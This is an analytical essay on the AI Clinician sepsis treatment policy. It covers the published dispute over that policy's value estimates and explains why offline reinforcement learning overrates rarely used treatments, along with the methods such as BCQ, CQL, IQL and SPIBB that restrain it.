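The AI Clinician is the best-known treatment policy learned from hospital records. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They trained it on records from one Boston hospital and tested it on records from hospitals across the United States. They concluded that its choices of fluid and vasopressor dose had a higher value, on average, than the doctors' choices. Another group published a detailed critique within four months, and the dispute that followed shows how hard it is to check such a claim without using the policy to treat patients.

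### Building the policy

The training data came from 17,083 MIMIC-III admissions of adults who met the Sepsis-3 criteria. The team tested the policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units in the eICU Research Institute database (eRI), the much larger private collection from which the public eICU data come. They dropped another 331 units, mainly because staff there recorded fluids or vasopressors fewer than six times a day on average. The team trained the policy to prevent deaths within 90 days but had to test it on deaths in hospital, because the eRI data don't follow patients after they leave.

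They also tried to remove patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment. Their rule excluded anyone who had received a vasopressor, was off it by the end of the recorded period and died within the next 24 hours. It would miss a patient who died two days after the switch to comfort care, or one who never had a vasopressor.

Each patient contributed up to 72 hours of data in four-hour steps, with 48 variables per step. A clustering algorithm, k-means, sorted these steps into 750 groups, placing each step in the group whose average it most resembled. These groups were the states, along with two more for death and discharge. The actions were the usual 25 dose combinations. The reward at the end was 100 points for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

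The team estimated the transition probabilities by counting how often patients moved from one state to another after each treatment. The training set, 80% of the MIMIC-III admissions, contained about 197,000 steps. With 750 states and 25 dose combinations, that averages about ten steps per state-treatment pair. Doctors chose some treatments far more often than others, so some pairs had many records and others had few or none. The team excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times.

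They then used policy iteration, which starts with an arbitrary policy and calculates the value of every state under it. In each state it switches to the treatment with the highest Q, recalculates the values, and repeats until no switch brings an improvement. Suppose 60 patients in one state received only fluid, and half moved to a state worth 80 points and half to a state worth 20. Another 20 patients received a low dose of norepinephrine, and 12 of them moved to the better state.

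| Treatment | Patients | Moved to the state worth 80 | Moved to the state worth 20 | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid only | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0.99 × (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20) = 49.5 |
| Low-dose norepinephrine | 20 | 12 | 8 | 0.99 × (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20) = 55.4 |

Policy iteration would choose norepinephrine for every future patient in this state. The treatments would have tied if two of the 20 outcomes had been reversed. The algorithm ignores this uncertainty because it treats the counts as exact probabilities.

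The team repeated the whole procedure on 500 different random selections of the training data, producing 500 policies, each with its own set of states. They estimated each policy's value on the remaining 20% of MIMIC-III by weighted importance sampling and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence bound. The best of 500 estimates is likely to be partly due to luck, so the test on the separate eRI patients was an important safeguard.

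### What it recommended

The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in eRI received a vasopressor 17% of the time, and they would have received one 30% of the time under the learned policy. When the doctors' vasopressor dose differed from the recommended one, it was lower in 75% of cases. Among patients who received less than recommended, the median shortfall was 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute, a moderate dose.

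In eRI, the doctors' policy had an estimated value of 56.9 points and the AI Clinician 84.5. Without discounting, a value of 84.5 would mean that about 8% of patients died, about half the actual hospital mortality of 16.4%. With discounting, the implied mortality is even lower. A survivor with a full 18-step record earns 100 × 0.99<sup>17</sup> = 84.3 points, so the estimate is about what the policy would score if every patient had a full record and survived. According to the 2018 paper, 10 to 15 years of attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had failed. An improvement this large from adjusting the doses of two old treatments is more likely to reflect a fault in the estimate than a real benefit.

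The AI policy's advantage was less certain in another of the paper's checks, in which the team kept the policy fixed and varied only the clustering used to describe the doctors' behaviour. The policy's lower confidence bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of these runs, so the advantage was unclear in about a third of them.

The second main finding was that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. For both fluid and vasopressor, it rose as the average gap widened in either direction. The same pattern would appear if the policy agreed with doctors mostly about milder cases. Doctors' vasopressor doses were very close to the recommendation 58% of the time, but most patients were on no vasopressor at any given time, and for many of them the policy recommended none.

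In its publicity, Imperial BRC (2018), the research centre that helped fund the work, said the system matched or beat the human doctor's decision 98% of the time. Health records cannot establish this figure, because they do not show how a patient would have fared on a different dose.

### Deep-learning versions

Komorowski had presented an earlier version of the clustered model in 2016. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2017) replaced the clusters with a neural network that took 47 measurements directly and estimated Q for each of the 25 dose combinations. The network could give different values to two patients with slightly different blood pressures, whereas a clustered model treats all patients in the same cluster as identical.

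The network had two features meant to make learning more reliable. Ordinary Q-learning tends to overestimate the value of treatments because it takes the maximum of several noisy estimates. The team reduced this error by using one network to choose the best next treatment and a second to score it. The network also estimated separately how well the patient was doing and how much the choice of treatment mattered. In one version, an autoencoder network first compressed the measurements.

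Raghu and colleagues plotted how often patients had died under the doctors' care at each level of estimated return. They then used this curve to convert the new policies' estimated returns into death rates.

| Policy | Estimated return | Estimated hospital mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 9.87 | 13.9% ± 0.5 |
| Network on raw measurements | 10.16 | 12.8% ± 0.5 |
| Network on compressed measurements | 10.73 | 11.2% ± 0.4 |

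The abstract reports a possible fall in mortality of up to 3.6 percentage points, which matches the difference between the top of the doctors' range (14.4%) and the bottom of the best policy's (10.8%). The central estimates differ by 2.7 points. The study's checks also conflict. The policy with the lowest estimated mortality gave fluid advice that looked poor in the matching analysis, where mortality fell as doctors' fluid doses moved further from its recommendations.

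The group's next paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, added intermediate rewards for changes in SOFA score and lactate. A one-point rise in SOFA reduced the reward by 0.125, a 1 mmol/L rise in lactate reduced it by about 1.5, and survival added 15 at the end. In effect, the policy learned mainly to lower lactate and keep the patient alive. Among patients with SOFA scores above 15, those whose care matched the policy did not have the best outcomes, and the paper advises against relying on the policy for such patients. It also warns that its value estimates may be unreliable, because they relied on the model's own predictions once a doctor's treatment differed from the policy's.

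The deep-learning policies also differed from the AI Clinician on vasopressors. They used vasopressors sparingly, as doctors did, which Raghu and colleagues considered sensible because many patients with sepsis do not have low blood pressure. The AI Clinician would have nearly doubled vasopressor use in eRI. Both teams trained their policies on MIMIC-III in four-hour steps and estimated that they would save lives. The deep-learning policies were trained on survival in hospital and the AI Clinician on survival to 90 days, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such different advice.

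### The zero-drug policy

In the original paper, Komorowski's team had estimated, for comparison, the value of a policy that never gave fluid or a vasopressor. In most of the 500 models, this zero-drug policy scored higher than the doctors. Jeter, Josef and colleagues pointed this out in February 2019 in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They argued that if a method scores leaving patients with sepsis untreated above the doctors' treatment, its high score for the AI Clinician cannot be trusted.

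Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They explained that the estimate for the zero-drug policy discards the records of patients who received either drug, so it is based on the healthiest patients, while the doctors' score includes everyone. They argued that this bias could not explain the AI Clinician's high score, because a policy that benefited from it would mostly recommend no treatment, and the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give.

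This explains the zero-drug score, but the estimate for the AI Clinician remains in doubt. The reply shows that the method can give a harmful policy a high value by scoring it on an unrepresentative group of patients. A policy that recommends small vasopressor doses could be overvalued in a similar way if the patients whose doctors gave small doses were less ill than the rest. To rule that out, the team would have had to report how many patients were heavily weighted and how ill they were, which the reply does not do.

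Jeter and colleagues also pointed out that when a patient dies despite good care and the AI Clinician would have recommended something different, the death counts against the doctors but has almost no weight in the AI Clinician's own score. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the method ignores cases where the policy and the doctors disagree, regardless of which was right. That is true of a policy chosen in advance, but the team had picked theirs from 500 for its high score, and picking this way favours policies that happen to disagree with doctors about patients who died. The eRI test would show whether the policy had scored well only by chance in the Boston data, but it would not reveal a bias that the method has in every hospital.

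### Doses that look wrong at the bedside

Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the system and looked at its advice for individual patients. One patient's mean arterial pressure was below the 65 mm Hg target for much of a 15-hour period. The policy recommended no treatment, which most intensive care doctors would consider dangerous.

Komorowski and colleagues called the example "cherry-picked" and correctly noted that it came from a different model. Jeter's group had used one-hour steps and 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs and 40% of whom had died. Their policy could therefore differ greatly from the AI Clinician's, which was trained on 17,083 patients with all degrees of illness. The example shows that this kind of training can produce dangerous advice, but it doesn't show that the AI Clinician gave such advice.

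Jeter and colleagues also warned of the opposite danger, giving a vasopressor to someone whose blood pressure is normal. They argued that a four-hour average can hide a brief collapse in pressure, so the algorithm could learn that patients with normal pressure do well on the drug.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours is "quite coarse", but argued that more patients should receive low-dose vasopressors and less fluid, including some who are not in shock. They cited a trial in which early norepinephrine brought shock under control more often. That trial enrolled patients with septic shock, so it provides little evidence about patients with normal blood pressure. Even in septic shock, giving vasopressors earlier with less fluid did not increase days alive and out of hospital in the ARISE FLUIDS trial. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that the model might have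 learned some wrong decisions, and said it was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

Jeter and colleagues wanted the algorithm to be rewarded for restoring blood pressure, since that is what the two treatments do. Komorowski and colleagues had a stronger answer to this criticism. They replied that treatments improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can still reduce long-term survival, and cited trials of each kind. Given that evidence, survival is a reasonable choice of reward.

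### Fit, rare doses and the eRI data

Jeter and colleagues asked for evidence that the 750-state model described real patients. In reply, Komorowski's team simulated 2.5 million patient courses under the doctors' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data, and the average course lasted 14.5 steps, against 14.4. This shows that the model can reproduce the care recorded in the data it was built from, but it is a weak test of the AI Clinician's advice, which depends on what happens when patients receive unusual doses.

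In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues also report that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the AI Clinician's recommended treatment in more than 5% of cases. They present this as evidence of safety, but in the other 237 states, nearly a third, doctors had chosen it in 5% of cases or fewer. An average state contains about 263 recorded steps, and 5% of that is 13. In many of those 237 states, the recommendation therefore depends on what happened after about a dozen decisions.

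Some of the criticism of the eRI data was mistaken. Jeter and colleagues calculated an implausibly high sepsis rate of 83.5% among eRI patients because they left out 901,383 patients without signs of a treated infection. Including those patients lowers the rate to about 10.4%.

A more serious discrepancy concerned patients who received less fluid than the policy advised. In MIMIC-III, those who received much less had nearly twice the mortality of those who received the advised amount. In eRI, a shortfall of as much as 1.2 litres seemed to make no difference. Komorowski and colleagues pointed to the small size of the MIMIC-III test set and to uncertainty about fluids. They also described a flaw in the plots, which average each patient's dose differences over time, so that a patient who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counts as having followed the policy exactly. Adding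 up the differences without letting them cancel gave what they called "a different picture". This weakens the original paper's finding that patients did best when their doses matched the AI Clinician's advice, because that finding came from the averaged plots.

### Counting hazardous recommendations

Three years later, members of the original team tested the AI Clinician for the kind of error Jeter's group had feared, and reported the results in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They worked with safety engineers and intensive care doctors to define four hazardous decisions, then counted how often the doctors in MIMIC-III had made each one and how often the AI Clinician would have. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

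| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Times the condition occurred | Times doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor level | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Low arterial and central venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Normal arterial pressure, high central venous pressure, more than 10 litres of fluid retained | Highest fluid level | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

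Across all four hazards, the doctors made 21,489 such decisions and the AI Clinician would have made 20,079, about 7% fewer. It did better than the doctors on three of the hazards, including untreated low blood pressure. The difference on the third hazard in the table was not statistically significant. The significance tests probably overstate the certainty because they assume that time points are independent, when many come from the same patient.

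These results answer part of Jeter's objection, since the AI Clinician left fewer patients with very low blood pressure untreated than the doctors did. But it would still have made thousands of hazardous decisions, and the comparison with doctors may make it look better than it is. Doctors left very low pressure untreated more than half the time, which seems too often to be simple negligence. The untreated patients tended to have lower SOFA scores and lactate, and Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. Some others were probably dying patients whom the exclusion rule had missed. A doctor who knows such things may be right not to treat the low pressure, but the same decision by the AI Clinician may be a mistake because it lacks some of this information.

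The team then retrained the policy with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision. Its hazardous recommendations fell to 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors made, but most of them remained. One likely reason is that the policy gives the same advice to everyone in a state, and a state may include both a patient with a blood pressure of 54 and others with normal pressure. A rule that checked each patient's blood pressure before showing a recommendation could block the hazardous ones.

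Festor and colleagues also estimated the value of each policy, at 0 for the doctors, 99.5 for the original AI Clinician and 90 for the retrained version. If survival was still worth plus 100 points and death minus 100, the doctors' score would mean that half their patients died, and the original AI Clinician's score would mean that almost none of its patients would die. In the 2018 cohort, 18.9% of patients died within 90 days. The scores therefore cannot show that making the policy safer would reduce survival only slightly, although Festor and colleagues conclude something close to that.

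### Simulations and shadow mode

Later work used the AI Clinician to study how doctors respond to treatment advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used its suggestions in 24 patient scenarios, chosen partly to include cases where it agreed with the original doctors about both drugs, one or neither. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) based its study of intensive care clinicians on the same model.

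Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic setting in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They placed doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a screen showing AI recommendations and an experimenter playing the nurse. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a similar experiment with six simulated sepsis patients, in which doctors prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour. The investigators prepared both safe and unsafe recommendations, and doctors in a pilot agreed with those labels 93% of the time. Such experiments can show whether doctors catch bad advice, but not whether the AI Clinician's own advice helps patients, because no real patient receives the treatment.

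The system has also moved into British hospitals in stages. The first study, XP1, was designed to run it in two National Health Service trusts in "shadow mode". The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* defines this as keeping the results from the doctors on duty. The investigators instead showed batches of patient data to off-duty intensive care doctors. They wanted to connect the software to live records and check its safety on current British patients. The study was observational, and FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* gives its estimated enrolment as 15.

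Its successor, XP2, would run the system in real time on dedicated bedside computers in four intensive care units, three at Imperial's hospitals and one at University College London's, according to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study*. A pilot of this size can test whether the system works on live data and whether doctors will use it, but it is too small to detect a plausible effect on deaths.

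The team also planned to check and retrain the model on Imperial's own patient records. According to HDR UK, which runs a catalogue of health data projects, one proposed test was whether past patients who had received the recommended dose did better. That would repeat the 2018 matching analysis in another hospital and have the same problem, because patients whose care matched the model's recommendation may have been less ill to begin with.

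The 2018 paper called for prospective evaluation in clinical trials. Eight years later, no published trial appears to have randomised patients to treatment with or without the AI Clinician's advice. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, finds that most of the evidence on using AI to tailor fluid treatment still comes from past records.

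## Actions that doctors rarely took

In many patient states, the AI Clinician recommended a treatment that doctors had chosen only about a dozen times. This is a predictable result of picking the treatment with the highest estimated value. Estimates based on few patients vary widely by chance, so the highest one often belongs to a rare treatment whose patients happened to do well. The support condition does little to prevent this, because a treatment that doctors gave even once can satisfy it.

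### Why the best-looking treatment is often a rare one

Suppose doctors can choose among 25 treatments in some state, that 70% of patients survive on every one of them, and that the records hold ten patients for each. For any single treatment, there is a 3% chance that all ten patients survived and a 12% chance that exactly nine did. But an algorithm looks for the best result among all 25:

| Best result among the 25 treatments | Probability |
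|---|---|
| 10 of 10 survived | 51% |
| 9 of 10 survived | 47% |
| 8 of 10 or fewer survived | 2% |

On average, the highest observed survival rate among the treatments is 95%. The algorithm will choose the treatment with that rate and predict 95% survival, but only 70% of future patients will survive. With 100 patients per treatment, the average prediction would be 79%, and with 1,000 it would be 73%.

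The algorithm can also choose a worse treatment when some treatments have far fewer records than others. Suppose one of the 25 is standard care, with 1,000 patients and a true survival rate of 80%, while the other 24 have ten patients each and a true survival rate of 70%. The estimate for standard care will be close to 80%, but there is a 98% chance that at least one rare treatment will have an estimated survival rate of 90% or more. If so, the algorithm will choose a rare treatment over standard care, and ten more patients in every hundred will die.

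### How the error reaches earlier decisions

The Bellman update uses the highest value in the next state to score the current treatment, so an overestimate at noon also raises the value of the earlier treatment that led to that state. Suppose fluid at eight o'clock leads to the state with 25 equal treatments, while norepinephrine leads to a state where doctors nearly always give one treatment and 80% of patients survive. The update gives fluid a value of 0.95 and norepinephrine 0.80. The algorithm chooses fluid, and 70% of patients survive instead of 80%. Thousands of records of fluid at eight o'clock would not correct the error, because they show only which state came next, and the error is in the value of that state.

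Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, give an exact formula for the error when the states and actions form a table. Let $\hat P$ be the transition frequencies in the records, $\hat Q$ the values computed from them, and $\varepsilon$ the true value minus the estimate. Then

$$\varepsilon(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \big(P - \hat P\big)(s' \mid s,a)\,\Big[r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,\hat Q(s',a')\Big] + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,\varepsilon(s',a').$$

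The error in a treatment's estimated value combines the error in predicting where that treatment leads with the average error in the estimated values of the treatments the policy would choose next. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 25-point error at the last of 18 steps still adds 21 points at the first step if the policy is certain to reach it.

Neural networks make this worse because they produce a value for every treatment, including those that no doctor in the records gave. Fujimoto and colleagues call errors in these estimates extrapolation error. They demonstrated it with a simulated robot that learns to hop. Two copies of one algorithm learned from the same data at the same time, but only one controlled the robot. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, the data came from an expert, and the algorithm soon assigned higher values to actions the expert had not taken.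 Its value estimates then grew out of control.

### How uneven the records are

*Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) uses data from 1.3 million outpatient visits for type 2 diabetes in Singapore. Doctors had 13 options. They left the treatment unchanged at 64.0% of visits and chose the rarest option at 0.01%, a ratio of 6,400 to 1. The imbalance was much smaller in the study's sepsis data, from MIMIC-III, where the most common of the 25 dose combinations accounted for 27.1% of steps and the rarest for 1.9%, or about 14 to 1.

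The sepsis ratio is an average over all patients, but an algorithm has to choose a treatment within a single state, so the ratio can understate the problem. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) provide a better measure in *ICU-Sepsis*. They used MIMIC-III and the AI Clinician's method to build a simulated sepsis environment for testing algorithms. They accept a treatment in a state only if doctors gave it there more than 20 times. In the current version, 2,238 of the 17,825 state-treatment pairs meet this threshold, or about three of the 25 treatments in an average state.

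Choudhary's team also built a version with the AI Clinician's lower cut-off of five, and calculated the best possible policy in each:

| | Cut-off of 20 | Cut-off of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival under the doctors' policy | 78% | 77% |
| Survival under the best policy | 88% | 96% |
| Average steps per patient under the best policy | 11.0 | 24.8 |

In the original data, 77% of patients survived and the average course had 13.3 steps. Lowering the cut-off to allow rarer treatments raised the best policy's survival by eight points and more than doubled the length of its patients' courses. Choudhary and colleagues suspect that the policy relied on rare treatments that had turned out well by chance. When they removed treatments at random to check this, results varied more with the lower cut-off. Some of the ten-point gain with the higher cut-off may also be luck, because the policy was evaluated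 on the same estimated transitions used to create it.

### Four ways to restrain the learner

Researchers have developed several methods that make an algorithm avoid treatments with little data. To compare them, suppose 1,000 patients reach the same state at the last decision before the outcome, and doctors have four treatments available:

| Treatment | Patients | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| A | 680 | 544 (80%) |
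| B | 300 | 258 (86%) |
| C | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| D | 0 | unknown |

Ordinary Q-learning chooses C, or even D if a neural network happens to give it a high value. A cautious analyst would probably prefer B, which beats A by more than chance would usually explain.

**Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ)** forbids rare treatments. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give the version for a fixed list of actions. A model first estimates $\mu(a \mid s)$, the probability that doctors choose each treatment. The policy then picks the highest value among the treatments that are common enough relative to the most common one:

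$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a\,:\;\mu(a \mid s)\,/\,\max_{b}\mu(b \mid s)\;>\;c}\; Q(s,a).$$

The same restriction applies to the maximum inside the Bellman update, so the value of a forbidden treatment cannot affect the values of earlier decisions. Setting the threshold $c$ to 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and setting it to 1 gives imitation of the doctors. With $c = 0.3$, treatment B is allowed because its ratio is 0.30/0.68 = 0.44, and C is excluded because its ratio is 0.03.

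The weakness of this rule is that it depends on a treatment's share of the records, not on how many patients received it. If 100,000 patients had reached this state instead of 1,000, 2,000 of them would have received treatment C, and BCQ would still forbid it. In a state that only ten patients reached, BCQ could allow a treatment given to three of them.

**Conservative Q-learning (CQL)** leaves every treatment available but lowers the values of those that doctors seldom chose. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training error. In its most common form, training minimises

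$$\alpha\, E_{s}\Big[\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - \sum_{a} \mu(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\big[(Q(s,a) - \text{target})^2\big],$$

where the target is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm behaves like a smooth maximum, so the first term pushes down whichever values are high. The second pushes up the values of treatments that doctors used. For a single decision in which each treatment has its own entry in a table, the minimum is at

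$$Q(s,a) = \hat q(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{p(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)} - 1\right), \qquad p(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}},$$

where $\hat q$ is the survival rate in the records. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value of C falls from 0.90 to 0.06. B falls from 0.86 to 0.83 and A rises from 0.80 to 0.84, so the algorithm chooses A, the doctors' favourite, although B has better survival and 300 patients behind it. With $\alpha = 0.01$ it chooses B. Treatment D has no data to hold its value up, so in a table its value keeps falling for as long as training continues. In a tutorial that applies the method to ICU-Sepsis, *Conservative Q-Learning for Safe Sepsis Treatment* (2026), some rarely used treatments reached values near −20, although no treatment can lead to an outcome worse than 0.

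Conservative Q-learning has a theoretical guarantee that, if $\alpha$ is large enough, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The guarantee covers the policy's average value and not each treatment, which is why the value of A could rise above its 80% survival. A smaller $\alpha$ is enough when there is more data, but the theory doesn't give a practical value of $\alpha$ for a given set of hospital records.

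**Implicit Q-learning (IQL)** never asks for the value of a treatment that is missing from the records. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum in the Bellman update with a state value $V(s)$, which they fit only to recorded treatments. Training minimises a lopsided squared error:

$$E\big[\,|\kappa - \mathbf{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\,\big], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

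The indicator $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. At $\kappa = 0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the treatments doctors gave. As $\kappa$ approaches 1, treatments valued above $V$ get more weight, and $V$ moves towards the value of the best recorded treatment. In the example, $V$ is 0.82 at $\kappa = 0.5$ and 0.85 at $\kappa = 0.9$. The algorithm then fits $Q(s,a)$ to $r + \gamma V(s')$, averaging over the states that followed, so that one patient's lucky recovery does not make a treatment look good. Finally, it trains a policy to imitate the doctors, weighting each recorded decision by $e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$.

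Doctors never gave treatment D, so the method has no recorded decisions to imitate and gives D no weight. It offers less protection against C, because an average over 20 patients can still be good by chance. With $\beta = 10$, the policy doubles C's share from 2% to 4%.

**Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB)** falls back on the doctors' choices. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, count how often each treatment occurs in each state. Below a minimum count $N_{\min}$, the learned policy copies the doctors' probability:

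$$\pi(a \mid s) = \mu(a \mid s) \quad \text{if } N(s,a) < N_{\min}.$$

The policy assigns the remaining probability to the highest-value treatment among those with enough data. With a minimum of 50, it gives C to 2% of patients, as the doctors did, and B to the other 98%.

The method assumes that the analyst knows the doctors' policy, which hospital records do not provide. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) extends the safety guarantee to a policy estimated from the same data. Copying the doctors' probabilities can also give a treatment to the wrong patients. If doctors gave C to the 2% of patients who had a particular reason to need it, and that reason is missing from the state, the learned policy will give C to a random 2%. Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant in which the policy may use a rare treatment less often than the doctors did, but never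 more often. This variant lacks the formal guarantee but was even safer in their experiments.

These are the percentages of the patients in the example who would receive each treatment:

| Policy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 68 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| Q-learning from a table | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| BCQ, $c = 0.3$ | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| CQL, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CQL, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
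| IQL, $\kappa = 0.9$, $\beta = 10$ | 53 | 43 | 4 | 0 |
| SPIBB, minimum of 50 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 0 |

None of the methods prescribes D, and all of them sharply limit C. They disagree about A and B, the two treatments with plenty of data, and the settings matter as much as the choice of method. Researchers usually choose settings by trying several and seeing which policy performs best, but nobody can observe how a policy performs from hospital records alone. The methods also don't remove unmeasured confounding. If doctors gave B to less ill patients for reasons the record does not show, every policy that prefers B wrongly credits B with those patients' better outcomes.

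### What caution costs

A policy that stays close to existing practice cannot improve on it much. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the size of the penalty in conservative Q-learning. In each state, leaving aside estimation error, the method underestimates the policy's value in proportion to

$$\sum_{a} \frac{\big(\pi(a \mid s) - \mu(a \mid s)\big)^2}{\mu(a \mid s)}.$$

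This penalty is zero when the policy matches the doctors. For a policy that always gives one treatment, it equals $1/\mu - 1$, which is 1 if doctors chose that treatment half the time, 19 if they chose it 5% of the time and 99 if they chose it 1% of the time. A better treatment that doctors rarely use therefore needs a much higher estimated value before the algorithm will recommend it. The same paper tested the method on simulated walking robots, using mixtures of expert and random behaviour. Performance fell as the share of random behaviour rose, even though the expert's actions were still in the data.

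In the diabetes study, Nambiar's team compared conservative Q-learning with a double Q-network, the kind of algorithm that Raghu and colleagues had used for sepsis. The double Q-network agreed with the doctors at 1.5% of visits. When a patient's blood sugar was above target, it recommended stronger treatment 97.5% of the time, compared with 40.3% for the doctors. It also broke the study's safety rules, such as the rule against starting metformin in patients with severe kidney disease, more often than the doctors did. Conservative Q-learning agreed with the doctors at 62.5% of visits and followed the safety rules at least 98.7% of the time.

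That agreement is less impressive given that a rule that never changed anyone's treatment would have agreed at about 64% of visits. Among patients above target, conservative Q-learning recommended stronger treatment 37.8% of the time, slightly less often than the doctors. Nambiar and colleagues suspect that doctors often left treatment unchanged because they lacked time or specialist experience. If so, the algorithm learned the habit it was supposed to correct. In sepsis, conservative Q-learning matched the doctors in 30.1% of steps, while always giving the lowest dose level of both drugs would have matched them in about 27%.

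To counter this, the team resampled the training data so that rare treatments appeared more often. With the strongest resampling, the algorithm recommended stronger treatment for 76.1% of diabetes patients above target, and its agreement with the doctors fell to 41.3%. But this resampling repeated the same records until the rarest treatment made up 776 times its original share of the data. Repeated records add no information about how patients respond, so a few lucky outcomes can again look like strong evidence.

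Even a method that only matches existing practice can be better than an unrestrained one. In the 2019 benchmark of Atari games, the data came from a single partly trained player, and most algorithms learned policies that did worse than that player. BCQ did at least as well as the player does when its random moves are removed. The paper compares BCQ to a robust form of imitation and acknowledges that merely matching the original player is often unsatisfactory. A sepsis policy that imitated average care would do little harm, but a hospital would have little reason to use it.

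### How much data would be enough

Theorists measure how well records cover a policy with a concentrability coefficient. A common form is

$$C^{\pi} = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\mu}(s,a)},$$

where $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often the policy would reach a state and give a treatment there, and $d^{\mu}(s,a)$ is how often this happens in the records. If doctors gave a treatment to 2% of patients in their first recorded state and the policy gives it to all of them, the coefficient is at least 50. In the bounds that Steier surveys, the number of records needed grows with this coefficient. When it is infinite, no method can reliably improve on current care without further assumptions. Conservative methods have an advantage here because they need good coverage of only one good policy, while ordinary Q-learning needs it for every policy that might look attractive.

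Guarantees that hold in the worst case require far more data than any hospital has. A bound in Laroche and colleagues gives the number of records of every state-treatment pair that would make an unrestrained policy safe:

$$N \geq \frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}.$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, $\zeta$ is the acceptable loss and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The formula requires about 17 billion records of each state-treatment pair, assuming 750 states, 25 treatments, a reward of 1 for survival, a discount factor of 0.99, an acceptable loss of five percentage points and a 5% chance of failure. The AI Clinician had an average of ten records per pair. SPIBB avoids this requirement by copying the doctors where data are scarce, but its own guarantee is also uninformative at realistic counts, because with a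 minimum of 50 records the theorem allows a loss larger than the whole range of possible outcomes. The evidence for SPIBB comes mainly from simulations, where it was safer and did better on average than its competitors across 100,000 trials.

A neural network can learn from similar patients instead of treating each state separately, but even a good model may still need a very large number of records. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, studied a very favourable case, in which the true value of every policy is a weighted sum of known features and the data cover all of those features well. They proved that estimating a policy's value can still require a number of records that grows exponentially with the number of steps, because small errors can multiply each time the calculation moves back a step. If the requirement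 only doubled at each step, 18 steps would multiply it by about 260,000.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved a related result for learning a policy. Even if the concentrability coefficient is small and the set of functions the algorithm can learn contains the correct values, the number of records the algorithm needs in the worst case grows with the number of states, or exponentially with some other feature of the problem. Detailed patient measurements make the number of possible states practically unlimited.

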